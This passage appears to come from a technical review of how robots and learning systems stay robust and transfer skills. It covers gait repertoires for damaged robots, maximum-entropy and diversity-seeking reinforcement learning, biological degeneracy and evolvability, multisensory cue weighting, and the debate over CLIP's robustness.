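LocoFormer found a three-legged gait as it walked, with no stored gaits. A robot can also prepare for injury by collecting many gaits beforehand, then searching them for one that still works when its usual gait fails. Such a collection might also help with new tasks, since a movement that is second best for one purpose may be best for another.

### A robot with thousands of gaits

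In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot such a collection. A gait consisted of 36 numbers that set how far, when and for how long each joint swung. Each number could take 21 values, so there were about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits, far too many to search after an injury.

They therefore sorted gaits by how much each leg was used. They measured the fraction of time each foot was on the ground and rounded it to 0, a quarter, a half, three quarters or 1. Six legs with five values each give 15,625 types of gait. A table, which they call a behaviour-performance map, stores the fastest gait found of each type.

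A program filled the map by simulating the undamaged robot on flat ground. It began with 400 random gaits. It repeatedly picked a stored gait at random, altered some of its numbers, simulated five seconds of walking and worked out the new gait's type. It stored the new gait if the map had no gait of that type or only a slower one. After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. Starting from stored gaits helped because a small change to a good gait of one type often produces a good gait of another. In a comparison after 20 million rounds, this method had filled 83% of the map with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while purely random gaits had filled 55% and averaged 0.06.

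When the real robot's speed drops by a set amount, it starts to search the map. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, plus a small bonus for gaits whose speed is uncertain, and measures how fast it actually walks. Then it corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. After one test, and ignoring measurement noise, the corrected prediction for a gait *x* is

v(x) = m(x) + k · [measured speed of the tested gait − m(tested gait)]

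Here *m* is the speed in the map, and *k* falls from 1 towards 0 as the way *x* uses the legs differs more from the tested gait. The robot repeats these steps until a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the robot has a broken leg and reaches only 0.10. For a similar gait that keeps one foot down for an extra quarter of the time, the similarity *k* is about 0.75, so a prediction of 0.38 drops to 0.15. For a gait that never uses a leg that the first gait kept on the ground all the time, *k* is only 0.06, and a prediction of 0.35 hardly changes. The robot tries this gait next. One failed test can rule out a family of similar gaits, even though the robot never identifies the damage.

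Cully and colleagues tested six conditions, with 40 runs in each, and compared the results with the tripod, a standard hand-designed gait in which the legs move in two sets of three.

| Condition | Tripod gait (m/s) | Median after the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
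| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight tests, though one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. The robot did not need to know in advance what kinds of damage to expect, and the simulation had never included damage.

Insects face a similar problem, because many of them also walk on alternating tripods. If a cockroach that had lost its middle legs kept its old rhythm, it would stand on two legs of the same side at each step. Instead, it steps with a front leg and the opposite hind leg together, like a trotting dog. The change comes so soon after the loss that a long search through stored gaits seems unlikely. Cully and colleagues compare their robot with an injured animal that tries out different limps, a comparison that may fit a dog better than a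 cockroach.

In simulations with one leg removed, most of the recovery came from having a varied set of good stored gaits. After 17 tests, the full method reached a median of 0.26 metres per second, compared with 0.21 for picking gaits from the map at random and 0.04 for searching all 36 numbers without a map.

The same map helped on slopes, although the program had built it on flat ground. In simulation, the undamaged robot found gaits faster than the tripod gait on every slope from a 20-degree descent to a 20-degree climb. With a leg missing, it needed fewer than 15 tests to find a gait faster than 0.2 metres per second on slopes of up to 10 degrees.

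An experiment with a robot arm comes closer to task transfer. The arm had eight joints and had to drop a ball into a bin. For each of about 11,000 gripper positions, its map stored the posture that bent the joints most evenly. The map did not depend on where the bin was. Given a target, the arm ranked the stored postures by their distance from it, so one map could serve any target within reach. If a joint stuck, the arm could choose a different posture that brought the gripper to the same place. The 210 runs varied the damage, so they test recovery from damage more directly than transfer to new targets. In 12 of 14 types of damage, the gripper always came within 5 cm of the bin's centre. In the other two it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the map did not contain the postures that would have worked.

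Stored alternatives are also useful only if the body can carry them out. *Reset-free trial and error*, a later method, assumes that some good ways of moving an intact robot will still work after damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that this holds mainly for complex machines such as humanoids and many-legged robots. A wheeled cart with one driven wheel has no other way to move if that wheel fails.

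LocoFormer, which adapts through memory, recovered from its locked knee in less time than the six-legged robot needed for a single test (about eight seconds). But LocoFormer had practised on many different simulated bodies, while the six-legged robot's map came from one. A robot that may fall during a test also needs a safe place to try eight gaits.

### Rewarding varied action

The stored gaits came from a program designed to collect them. Reinforcement learning usually does the opposite and settles on one best way of acting. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes this by adding a reward for variety:

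J(π) = average over episodes of Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α·H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and H is the entropy of the policy π, which is zero if the policy always chooses the same action and highest if it chooses all actions equally often. The coefficient α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward.

Suppose a robot arm can reach a shelf by passing to the left of a jar, for a reward of 2, or to the right, for a reward of 1. An ordinary learner always goes left. The best policy goes left 73% of the time with α = 1 and 55% of the time with α = 5. If a cereal box then blocks the left side, the ordinary learner always fails, while the policy with α = 1 succeeds in 27% of attempts. When nothing is in the way, however, that policy earns an average reward of 1.73 instead of 2.

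*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) shows that variety also protects against an opponent who picks the worst change to the rewards. Say the opponent knows how often the arm takes each route and may lower the two rewards by d₁ and d₂, provided that e^d₁ + e^d₂ is at most *e*. If the arm always goes left, the opponent lowers the left reward by 1, leaving 1. If the arm goes left 73% of the time, the worst the opponent can do is lower the left reward by 0.69, which forces it to raise the right one by 0.31. Both routes are then worth 1.31. In general, the worst-case reward equals the ordinary reward plus the entropy, minus a constant, so a policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises its worst-case reward.

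Their main theorem extends this from changed rewards to changed physics. It guarantees a minimum reward under every change up to a certain total size, which is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode. The change can be large in a few states or small in many. To get this guarantee for a reward r, the learner has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward, which uses the logarithm of r and adds a term for how unpredictable each next state is. That term is hard to calculate without a model of the environment, unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The measure of change also becomes infinite when a movement that used to be possible no longer is, so strictly the theorem covers a slippery floor or a push but not a solid box.

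In simulations, maximum-entropy training also helped policies get past obstacles. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier on the usual route. The ordinary policy almost always hit it, while the maximum-entropy policy, which had learned many routes, often got past. When they moved the puck 20 steps into the episode, only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight (α) coped with the larger displacements. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst direction in which to move the hole. Both kinds of policy almost always succeeded after small moves, but only the maximum-entropy policy did at 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither did beyond that.

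In a navigation task, an ordinary policy with added random noise could get round a new obstacle, but only with enough noise that it also strayed into areas with a heavy penalty. The maximum-entropy policy varied its path less near those areas and more where mistakes carried a small penalty.

### Learning distinct solutions

A policy that varies each action does not remember which routes it knows, so it can't deliberately choose another after hitting a box. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained a policy to keep its solutions apart. At the start of each episode the policy receives a label, such as a number from 1 to 5, and keeps it until the end. A second network tries to guess the label from the states the policy visits, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is easy:

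bonus = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability the second network gives to the correct label z in state s, and p(z) is the chance of drawing that label. With five labels, p(z) is 0.2. The bonus is about 1.5 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and zero if it gives all five labels equal probability. The policy collects the bonus only when its total reward is close to the best an ordinary policy achieved. Without this condition, it could earn the bonus by doing five different useless things. In a changed environment, the agent tries each label once and keeps the one that does best.

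On a simple navigation task, this produced distinct paths to the goal, whereas a standard maximum-entropy learner almost always went straight there. This helps check the previous result, since Eysenbach and Levine also found that variety gave robustness only when α was fairly large.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the method prepares an agent for changed environments that meet two conditions. The best policy for the new environment must have been nearly as good as the best one in the old environment, and it must lead through the same states in both. A box across the shortest path usually meets both conditions, because the slightly longer way round was already available and the box doesn't affect it. A motor that has lost half its strength is likely to break the second condition, because the same commands now produce different movements. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions,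 and enough labels to cover the possible solutions.

They tested three simulated walkers with an obstacle in the way, a brief push on a joint, and motors that failed for part of the run. In every test, the method was at least as robust as the standard maximum-entropy learner, even when that learner also had five policies to choose from. A simpler combination of the two rewards, without the condition on performance, did better than the method in one test of motor failure. All the methods failed when the disturbance was strong enough. The scores of one simulated runner's five solutions show why it mattered which one was chosen; higher (less negative) is better.

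| Force on a joint | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 | Solution 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Solution 3 performed worst without a push but by far the best at a force of 500. An agent that kept only its best solution from training would have kept solution 5.

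Like the six-legged robot, the agent changes solutions between attempts, so it needs a chance to try again under the same conditions. The method therefore suits a lasting problem, such as a broken leg, better than a box that slides into the way once. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the learned behaviours might also serve new tasks, but they leave this to future work.

### Different parts that do the same job

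Biologists call this kind of reserve degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described it in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. For example, a cell can make ATP, the molecule that powers most of its work, through glycolysis or through oxidative phosphorylation. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* distinguishes degeneracy from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. *Multistability and metastability* gives the example of movement, in which many combinations of muscles can produce the same result. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of a small nerve network that produce the same rhythm with quite different connections and cell properties, and recordings from animals show the same pattern.

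Different ways of doing the same thing tend to fail for different reasons. A cell short of oxygen can't rely on oxidative phosphorylation to make ATP, but it can still use glycolysis. A second copy of the oxidative phosphorylation machinery would stop along with the first, because it also needs oxygen.

Having different parts that can do the same job could also link robustness to transfer. A spare gripper of the same kind helps a robot arm only if the first one breaks. An arm that can either lift a mug by its handle or scoop it up from below can still lift the mug when the handle is greasy, and can also pick up a bowl that has no handle. *Degeneracy*, a paper on evolution, similarly argues that having different parts for the same job makes organisms both robust and better able to evolve, though it presents this partly as speculation and calls for more research.

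### Robustness to mutation and new forms

Evolutionary biologists have debated a related question for longer. They define robustness as the ability to keep a trait when genes mutate, and evolvability as the ability to produce heritable variation that selection can act on. The two seem opposed, since an organism that mutations barely affect produces little such variation. Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, used RNA to resolve the conflict. An RNA molecule is a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape, and a computer can predict the shape from the sequence.

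Suppose each sequence has 100 possible single mutations. For a robust shape, 60 of them leave the shape unchanged and the rest lead to 10 new shapes. For a fragile shape, 20 leave it unchanged and the rest lead to 20 new shapes. A single fragile molecule can therefore reach more new shapes in one mutation than a single robust molecule. But harmless mutations let a population with the robust shape spread over many sequences, which may each mutate into different new shapes. If it spreads over 50 sequences, it may have up to 500 new shapes one mutation away. A population with the fragile shape that spreads over only 5 sequences has at most 100.

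Wagner found this pattern in RNA, where robustness and evolvability trade off for single sequences but are positively correlated for shapes. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* points out that the argument covers which sequences are neighbours but not how populations move among them. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) address this movement in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, starting from the fact that a harmless mutation can change which new forms the next mutation can reach.

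Some experiments support a positive link between robustness and the ability to evolve. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) reports that laboratory populations of the virus that were more robust to mutation evolved heat tolerance more readily. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) found that robustness helped self-copying computer programs evolve over the long term in simple environments.

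### Evolving under changing goals

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) use simulations to show that adaptability and robustness to mutation also do not always go together. They evolved small logic circuits to compute a target function of four inputs, such as "either *x* and *y* differ, or *w* and *z* differ". In some runs the target never changed. In others it switched every 20 generations to one built from similar pieces, such as "either *x* and *y* are equal, or *w* and *z* differ". They did the same with RNA shapes.

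After a few thousand generations, populations with changing targets could adapt to a change of target with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Populations that had evolved under a fixed target took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. In the populations with changing targets, the genome had evolved so that one mutation at certain positions turned a whole module from "differ" to "equal", mostly without affecting the others.

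The benefit extended to new targets only if they were built in the same way as the old ones. Parter and colleagues mixed the two kinds of population and set a target that combined familiar pieces in a new way. Descendants of the changing-target population took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% with RNA. When the target included one entirely new piece, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but with RNA there was no significant difference. Neither population had an advantage on random targets. Braun and colleagues found a similar limit in people who had practised reaching under rotations.

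The populations with a fixed target were more robust to mutation. Their genomes had drifted to where most mutations do no harm, while the other populations had genomes that a single mutation could turn into a solution for an earlier target. This shows that selection for quick change can lower robustness to mutation. It doesn't contradict Wagner, whose positive link concerns shapes that many sequences can produce.

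### Evolving a trait and learning a skill

These results concern populations over generations, whereas a robot or an animal that meets an obstacle is one individual with a few tries. A lineage can lose most of its members to bad mutations and still succeed. Robustness to mutation is also weak evidence of whether an animal can cope with a blocked path. *How evolution learns to generalise* defends the comparison by treating evolution as a kind of learning, in which past selection shapes which new variations are likely, much as past examples shape a learner's guesses. This makes the simulations of Parter and colleagues good evidence that varied but related problems can prepare a system for new ones, but it doesn't show that an individual with several ways to lift a mug will be better at loading a dishwasher.

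Cully and colleagues' robot got its map of behaviours from 40 million rounds of random change and selection in simulation, then used that map within its own working life. The experiments therefore support the idea that evolution, or a designer, can supply the alternatives and an individual can choose among them.

Keeping alternatives has drawbacks in each of these systems. The circuits that adapted quickly usually had more gates than their current target required. When Parter and colleagues then kept the target fixed and slightly favoured small circuits, the ability to change faded within a few tens of generations. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) describes another drawback using a mathematical model. If one trait protects another from disturbances, flaws in the protected trait matter less, so selection on it weakens and it often evolves into a version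 that uses fewer resources and performs worse. Training could have a similar effect on a robot arm that can always fall back on a second grasp, because a clumsy first grasp would then reduce its reward only slightly.

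## Combining several sources of information

A robot arm that knows two grasps has a second way to lift a mug, and one with both a camera and a sense of touch has a second way to find it. Each kind of input, such as vision, touch, sound or text, is called a modality. Ernst (2006) notes that when several sources provide the same information, one can replace another that fails, and together they can give a more reliable estimate than any one alone. Both advantages concern robustness. They would also help with transfer if a system could learn in one task when to rely on each source and use that knowledge in the next.

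### Weighting sources by reliability

Suppose a robot arm's camera puts a mug's handle 10 cm from the edge of a shelf, while the gripper, which is touching the handle, puts it at 12 cm. Both readings contain random error. The average squared error, or variance, is 1 for the camera and 4 for touch. If the errors are independent and the arm gives the camera's reading a weight *w* and the touch reading 1 − *w*, the combined estimate has variance

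w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_T²

where σ_V² and σ_T² are the variances of vision and touch. This is smallest when each weight is proportional to one divided by the source's variance:

w = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

The camera therefore gets a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. Its variance is 0.8, which is lower than that of either source. A plain average would give 11 with a variance of 1.25, slightly worse than the camera alone.

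The benefit of combining sources depends on the weights changing when a source gets worse, for example when steam on the lens raises the camera's variance to 25.

| Method | Variance with a clear lens | Variance with a steamed lens |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 | 25 |
| Touch alone | 4 | 4 |
| Both, weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| Both, weights updated | 0.8 | 3.4 |

A second source of information can make a system less robust. With fixed weights, an arm with two senses does four times worse than an arm with touch alone.

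Updating the weights by variance is not enough if a source is wrong. Suppose the camera's picture freezes and someone then slides the mug to 30 cm. The picture is still sharp, so the camera keeps its weight of 0.8, and the arm reaches for 14 cm, where there is nothing. The only sign of the error is the 20 cm disagreement between the two readings, about nine times the typical difference, and the arm has to detect from this that the readings no longer describe the same thing.

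### How people combine their senses

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people weight sight and touch by their reliability. Participants judged which of two ridges, each about 55 mm high, was taller. They saw each ridge as a pattern of dots and felt it between thumb and finger through devices that pushed back like a solid surface. Ernst and Banks made the view less reliable by randomly moving the dots nearer or farther away.

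They first measured each sense alone. The smallest height difference people could reliably detect was about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch. By sight, it was 4% with a clean view and 20% with the noisiest. These thresholds are proportional to the spread of each sense's errors, so the formula predicts a weight for vision of about 0.82 with the clean view and 0.15 with the noisiest.

People then saw and felt ridges at the same time, and on some trials the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. For example, if a ridge looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high, and a person judged it equal to an ordinary ridge of 57 mm, the estimate was five sixths of the way from the felt height to the seen one, so vision had a weight of 0.83. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. People could also detect smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, as the formula predicts.

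The amount of noise varied at random between trials, so people must have set the weights during the one second they saw each ridge. Ernst and Banks suggest that the brain could set them without calculating variances. If different neurons respond most to different heights, a clearer view produces a sharper peak of activity. Multiplying the patterns from sight and touch would then favour the sharper one.

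The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks suspected that people might discount one sense if the difference were larger. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied such cases with flashes of light and brief tones. On each trial, 19 people got a flash, a tone or both, each from one of five positions, and reported where they thought each had come from. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of a pedestrian who hears a motor and should combine the sound with the sight of a car only if the sound comes from that car.

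In the model of Körding and colleagues, an observer compares two explanations, one cause for both signals (C = 1) or two separate causes (C = 2). If *x* stands for the two sensed positions, the probability of a common cause is

P(C = 1 | x) = p(x | C = 1)·p_common / [ p(x | C = 1)·p_common + p(x | C = 2)·(1 − p_common) ]

Here p_common is the probability the observer gave to a common cause before sensing anything. The observer then estimates the sound's position under each explanation and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its explanation.

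Körding and colleagues estimated from the responses that people's visual errors were typically 2.1°, that their hearing errors were typically 9.2°, and that p_common averaged 0.28. People also tended to expect things straight ahead. With these averages, the model gives the following results for a light sensed straight ahead.

| Sensed angle of the sound | Chance of a common cause | Estimate of the sound's position without the light | Estimate with the light |
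|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 37% | 3.2° | 2.1° |
| 10° | 31% | 6.4° | 4.6° |
| 20° | 14% | 12.8° | 11.2° |
| 30° | 3% | 19.2° | 18.8° |

The light shifts the sound's perceived location more than a quarter of the way to the centre at 10° and has almost no effect at 30°. People's responses followed this pattern. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97% of the variation in 250 response frequencies, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the two signals. The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reports that people and other primates change gradually from combining signals to separating them as the signals move apart.

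A robot arm with the same ability could ignore its frozen camera. The calculation also does not depend on what the arm will do with the mug, so in principle the arm could use it in any task. But these experiments tested people on only one kind of judgement at a time, so they did not measure transfer.

### Sight and touch in a walking robot

Engineers can have a robot learn how much to rely on each source. The A1 robot of Kumar, Fu and colleagues could feel a step only after hitting it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a map of the ground's height, built from laser scans or depth cameras. The map let ANYmal lift its legs before reaching a step, but such maps are often wrong outdoors. Deep snow and tall grass look like firm ground, overhanging branches appear as tall obstacles, and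 a shiny metal floor once appeared to contain a trench. When the robot's feet slip, it also misjudges its position and puts the map in the wrong place.

Miki and colleagues trained the robot's policy in simulation in two stages. A "teacher" policy learned by trial and error with exact information about the terrain, friction and outside forces. A "student" policy, which received only what a real robot can sense, then learned to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain. The student's recurrent network summarises the readings so far in a list of numbers, b′. It then calculates how much of the map to use:

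α = sigmoid(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ l

Here *l* is a list of features taken from the height map, and g_a and g_b are small networks. The sigmoid turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. The result, *b*, is the robot's belief about its surroundings. A feature passes into this belief if its α is near 1, but if α is near 0, the robot has to depend on b′, which includes what its legs have felt. The network sets α without being given a measure of how reliable the map is.

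The policy can learn this because the simulated map was unreliable in varied ways. In 60% of training episodes the map had ordinary noise, in 30% it had large offsets, as when the robot misjudges its position, and in 10% it was almost useless. The program also shifted the map's heights by different amounts on different patches of ground, to imitate walking from a path into snow or plants. The map could therefore become misleading during a walk, so the policy benefited from continuing to check it.

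ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain loop in Switzerland without falling, on slopes of up to 38%. It took 78 minutes, where a hiking planner suggested 76, and people helped only to reattach a shoe and change batteries. In a test with wooden steps, it reliably climbed heights of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller that sensed the ground only by feel began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked on flat ground at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the earlier controller. These comparisons are between two complete controllers, so they are better evidence for the value of seeing the ground than for the value of the gate α.

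Other tests deliberately misled the robot. It prepared to step onto a foam block that looked solid, then lowered its estimate of the ground's height as its foot sank in. It walked into a transparent block as if the floor were flat, then raised its estimate and climbed over. With its sensors covered, it bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed the rest. On a slippery platform, its map became unstable as it walked, and it relied on feedback from its legs until the map recovered. The foam, the transparent block and the slippery platform are close to runtime obstacles, because the robot discovered each problem only on contact.

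The robot might step off a cliff because its sensors can't detect the ground below the edge and its policy acts as if the surface continues. Miki and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty explicitly, for example by probing the ground with a foot. It also could not free a leg stuck in a narrow hole or climb onto a high ledge, which require movements very unlike walking. Combining sight and touch made walking robust but did not add other skills. *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) later used the same kind of belief network for walking in a two-legged robot.

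### A selector that carries over

ANYmal learned its gate together with walking, so the experiment can't show whether a rule for choosing sources would work for another task. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* by training the rule separately from the task. Their design comes from global workspace theory, which holds that specialised brain systems, such as those for vision and language, exchange information through a shared space of limited capacity.

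Each input first goes through a frozen network for its own modality. A small encoder then turns the result into a vector in the shared space. The researchers trained these encoders so that the vectors for a picture and its description resemble each other, and so that the system can reconstruct each input from the others. The state of the workspace is a weighted sum of the vectors gᵢ:

z = tanh( Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ )

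The selector computes the weights αᵢ. It begins with equal weights and turns the resulting *z* into a "query", a list of numbers. It turns each gᵢ into a "key", using the same calculation for every modality. To score a modality, it multiplies the query and that modality's key item by item and adds up the products. A softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05.

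Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained the workspace on clean data, then froze it and trained a classifier for each task, also on clean data. Finally, they froze the classifiers too and trained only the selector, on corrupted data. Any gain in robustness at this stage must come from the selector.

One dataset, Simple Shapes, presents each coloured shape as a picture, a text description and a list of attributes. The five tasks are to identify the shape, colour, rotation, position and size. In training, one randomly chosen input was clean and the other two contained noise. The selector therefore couldn't succeed by relying on the majority of inputs and had to recognise corrupted ones. The second dataset, MM-IMDb, consists of film posters and plot summaries, and the task is to predict each film's genres. The researchers corrupted either the poster or the text in up to four realistic ways at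 once.

They compared the selector with two existing methods, DynMM and GMU, which also learn to weight or choose between inputs but were trained end to end on the corrupted data.

| Method | Parameters trained on corrupted shapes | Parameters trained on corrupted films |
|---|---|---|
| Selector on the frozen workspace | 4,544 | 0.06 million |
| DynMM | 92,578 | 4.48 million |
| GMU | 113,340 | 5.01 million |

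All three methods performed poorly when the amount of corruption differed from that in training, but the selector outperformed the other two at most of these levels. Its weights fell as corruption increased, with a correlation of −0.64 on shapes and −0.29 on films.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the selector on one task and used it on the others without further training. In the shapes dataset, for example, it could learn to ignore noisy inputs while naming colours and then have to ignore them while naming positions. In the film dataset, each task was to predict a different group of genres. On both datasets, the selector improved accuracy over random weights as much on the new tasks as on the one it had learned. DynMM and GMU transferred poorly, even with new classifiers trained on the new tasks.

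Another test changed which modality was reliable. During training on shapes, one of the three inputs was always noisy, so training only encouraged the selector to ignore it. In the test, that input was sometimes the only clean one. The selector's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while DynMM and GMU did much worse, again despite further training of their classifiers. In a harder version, the selector trained with two modalities and then received a third that was absent from training. It gave the new modality weights much like those of the familiar ones, and accuracy rose, partly because only one of three inputs was now noisy instead of one of two. DynMM and GMU could not be tested this way because they accept only a fixed number of inputs.

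These results connect robustness to transfer more directly than most of the evidence on other mechanisms, because the selector learned to handle bad inputs on one task and could then do so on others. This is probably because the frozen encoders represent every modality in the same form and the selector applies the same calculation to all of them. It can then learn to recognise noise in general, rather than only noisy pictures in a colour-naming task.

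However, the comparison doesn't separate the selector's contribution from the workspace's. The workspace had learned to reconstruct all the information in its inputs, including what the other tasks would need. DynMM and GMU learned from a single task and may have discarded that information, as Speicher and colleagues' network did when it learned to ignore pasted objects. Giving DynMM and GMU the same frozen workspace would show how much the selector contributes.

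The new tasks also differed little from the training tasks. Each already had a classifier trained on clean data, so only the ability to ignore corruption had to transfer. Four of the five shape tasks are easy questions about the same picture as the fifth, and the film tasks are groups of labels from one list. The shapes dataset is large but very simple, with 500,000 training examples for the classifiers and 1,000 test examples. The film dataset is more realistic but small, with 15,552 training films, and even four corruptions lowered performance without the selector by only 7%. All the inputs were static, so the selector was never tested on a source that failed partway through a task.

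### Whether captions make image models robust

A second modality can also help when it is present only during training. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions, loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, half as much as most models trained on ImageNet. Researchers disagree about whether the captions explain the smaller drop.

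In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, their variety, the captions used in training, the captions used as labels in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each picture to its own caption rather than another picture's. Results from Miller and colleagues had already ruled out the number of pictures.

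To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model to match the pictures with this text and another to predict their ordinary labels. On most shifts, both models followed the same linear trend between accuracy before and after the shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first model with CLIP's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

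Fang and colleagues also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They trained a network on 14.8 million Flickr pictures without captions, by teaching it to recognise altered versions of the same picture. Then they fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose text contained exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, while a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Changing the wording of CLIP's test captions did not raise effective robustness more than mixing in random guesses would, and contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone added little or no effective robustness. They conclude that the variety of the pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. On this view, captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied pictures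 from the web without labelling them.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that the loss and the captions also matter. Their proof concerns a simple case with two features, such as an animal's appearance and its background. Suppose appearance averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a spread of 1, while the background is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In 95% of the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier using only the background would be right 95% of the time in training, but only 50% of the time if each animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Ordinary training on labels tends towards this shortcut because the background varies little within each class.

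Matching pictures with captions rewards something else. Many cows stand on much the same grass, so the background does not help to tell one cow picture's caption from another's, whereas the animal's appearance does. In the theory, a feature's weight depends on how strongly it varies together in pictures and captions. Here the score for "cow" becomes approximately

2 × appearance + 0.9 × background

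When animals appear equally often on their usual background and on the other one, this model is right 93% of the time on the usual background and 71% on the other, or 82% overall.

Xue and colleagues describe a second benefit, in which captions for one class teach the model about another. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a model trained on labels may treat the leaves as essential. A picture of a wolf beside a bare tree can correct this if its caption mentions the tree. Both benefits depend on captions that describe such details. If captions are only labels, the proof predicts no gain in robustness.

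The proof assumes linear networks and a simplified loss, although Xue and colleagues report that experiments with CLIP models on real captioned pictures support the result. The captions may explain part of the disagreement. Flickr text often gives little useful information beyond the object's name, so the theory might predict only a small benefit in the ImageNet experiment. The theory is harder to reconcile with the network trained almost without language, which was about as robust as CLIP although it learned its categories from labels. But the caption-trained models in these two comparisons reached only 31.5% and 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and captions might matter more in stronger models.

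Others regard the question as open. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) says that researchers have not yet identified which difference makes CLIP robust. *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes both positions and finds no consensus. Training large models on the same varied set of pictures, with captions ranging from single words to full descriptions, would test the two accounts more directly.

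Captions could still contribute to transfer, since they let CLIP try a new classification task without any training on it, but they may not make its features better for learning new tasks. A study by Benjamin Devillers and others, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that models trained on both pictures and text were not consistently better at learning new tasks from a few examples than models trained on only one of them. If varied pictures make CLIP robust and captions let it take on new tasks, it has the two abilities for partly different reasons.

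### Models that lean on one source

The methods described so far were mostly tested by the people who designed them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods under the same experimental setup, using 7,402 trained networks. The nine are ordinary training on the pooled data and eight methods designed to help multimodal models with unfamiliar conditions. The table gives average accuracy in conditions absent from training, next to that of a model trained directly on those conditions.

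| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Best specialised method (%) | Trained on the test conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen, from video and sound | 59.78 | 64.87 | 71.05 |
| Actions by a new kind of performer (human, animal or cartoon), from video and sound | 68.93 | 70.95 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions, from vibration and sound | 69.90 | 78.23 | 99.87 |
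| Sentiment in a new dataset, from video, sound and text | 65.63 | 66.60 | 75.22 |

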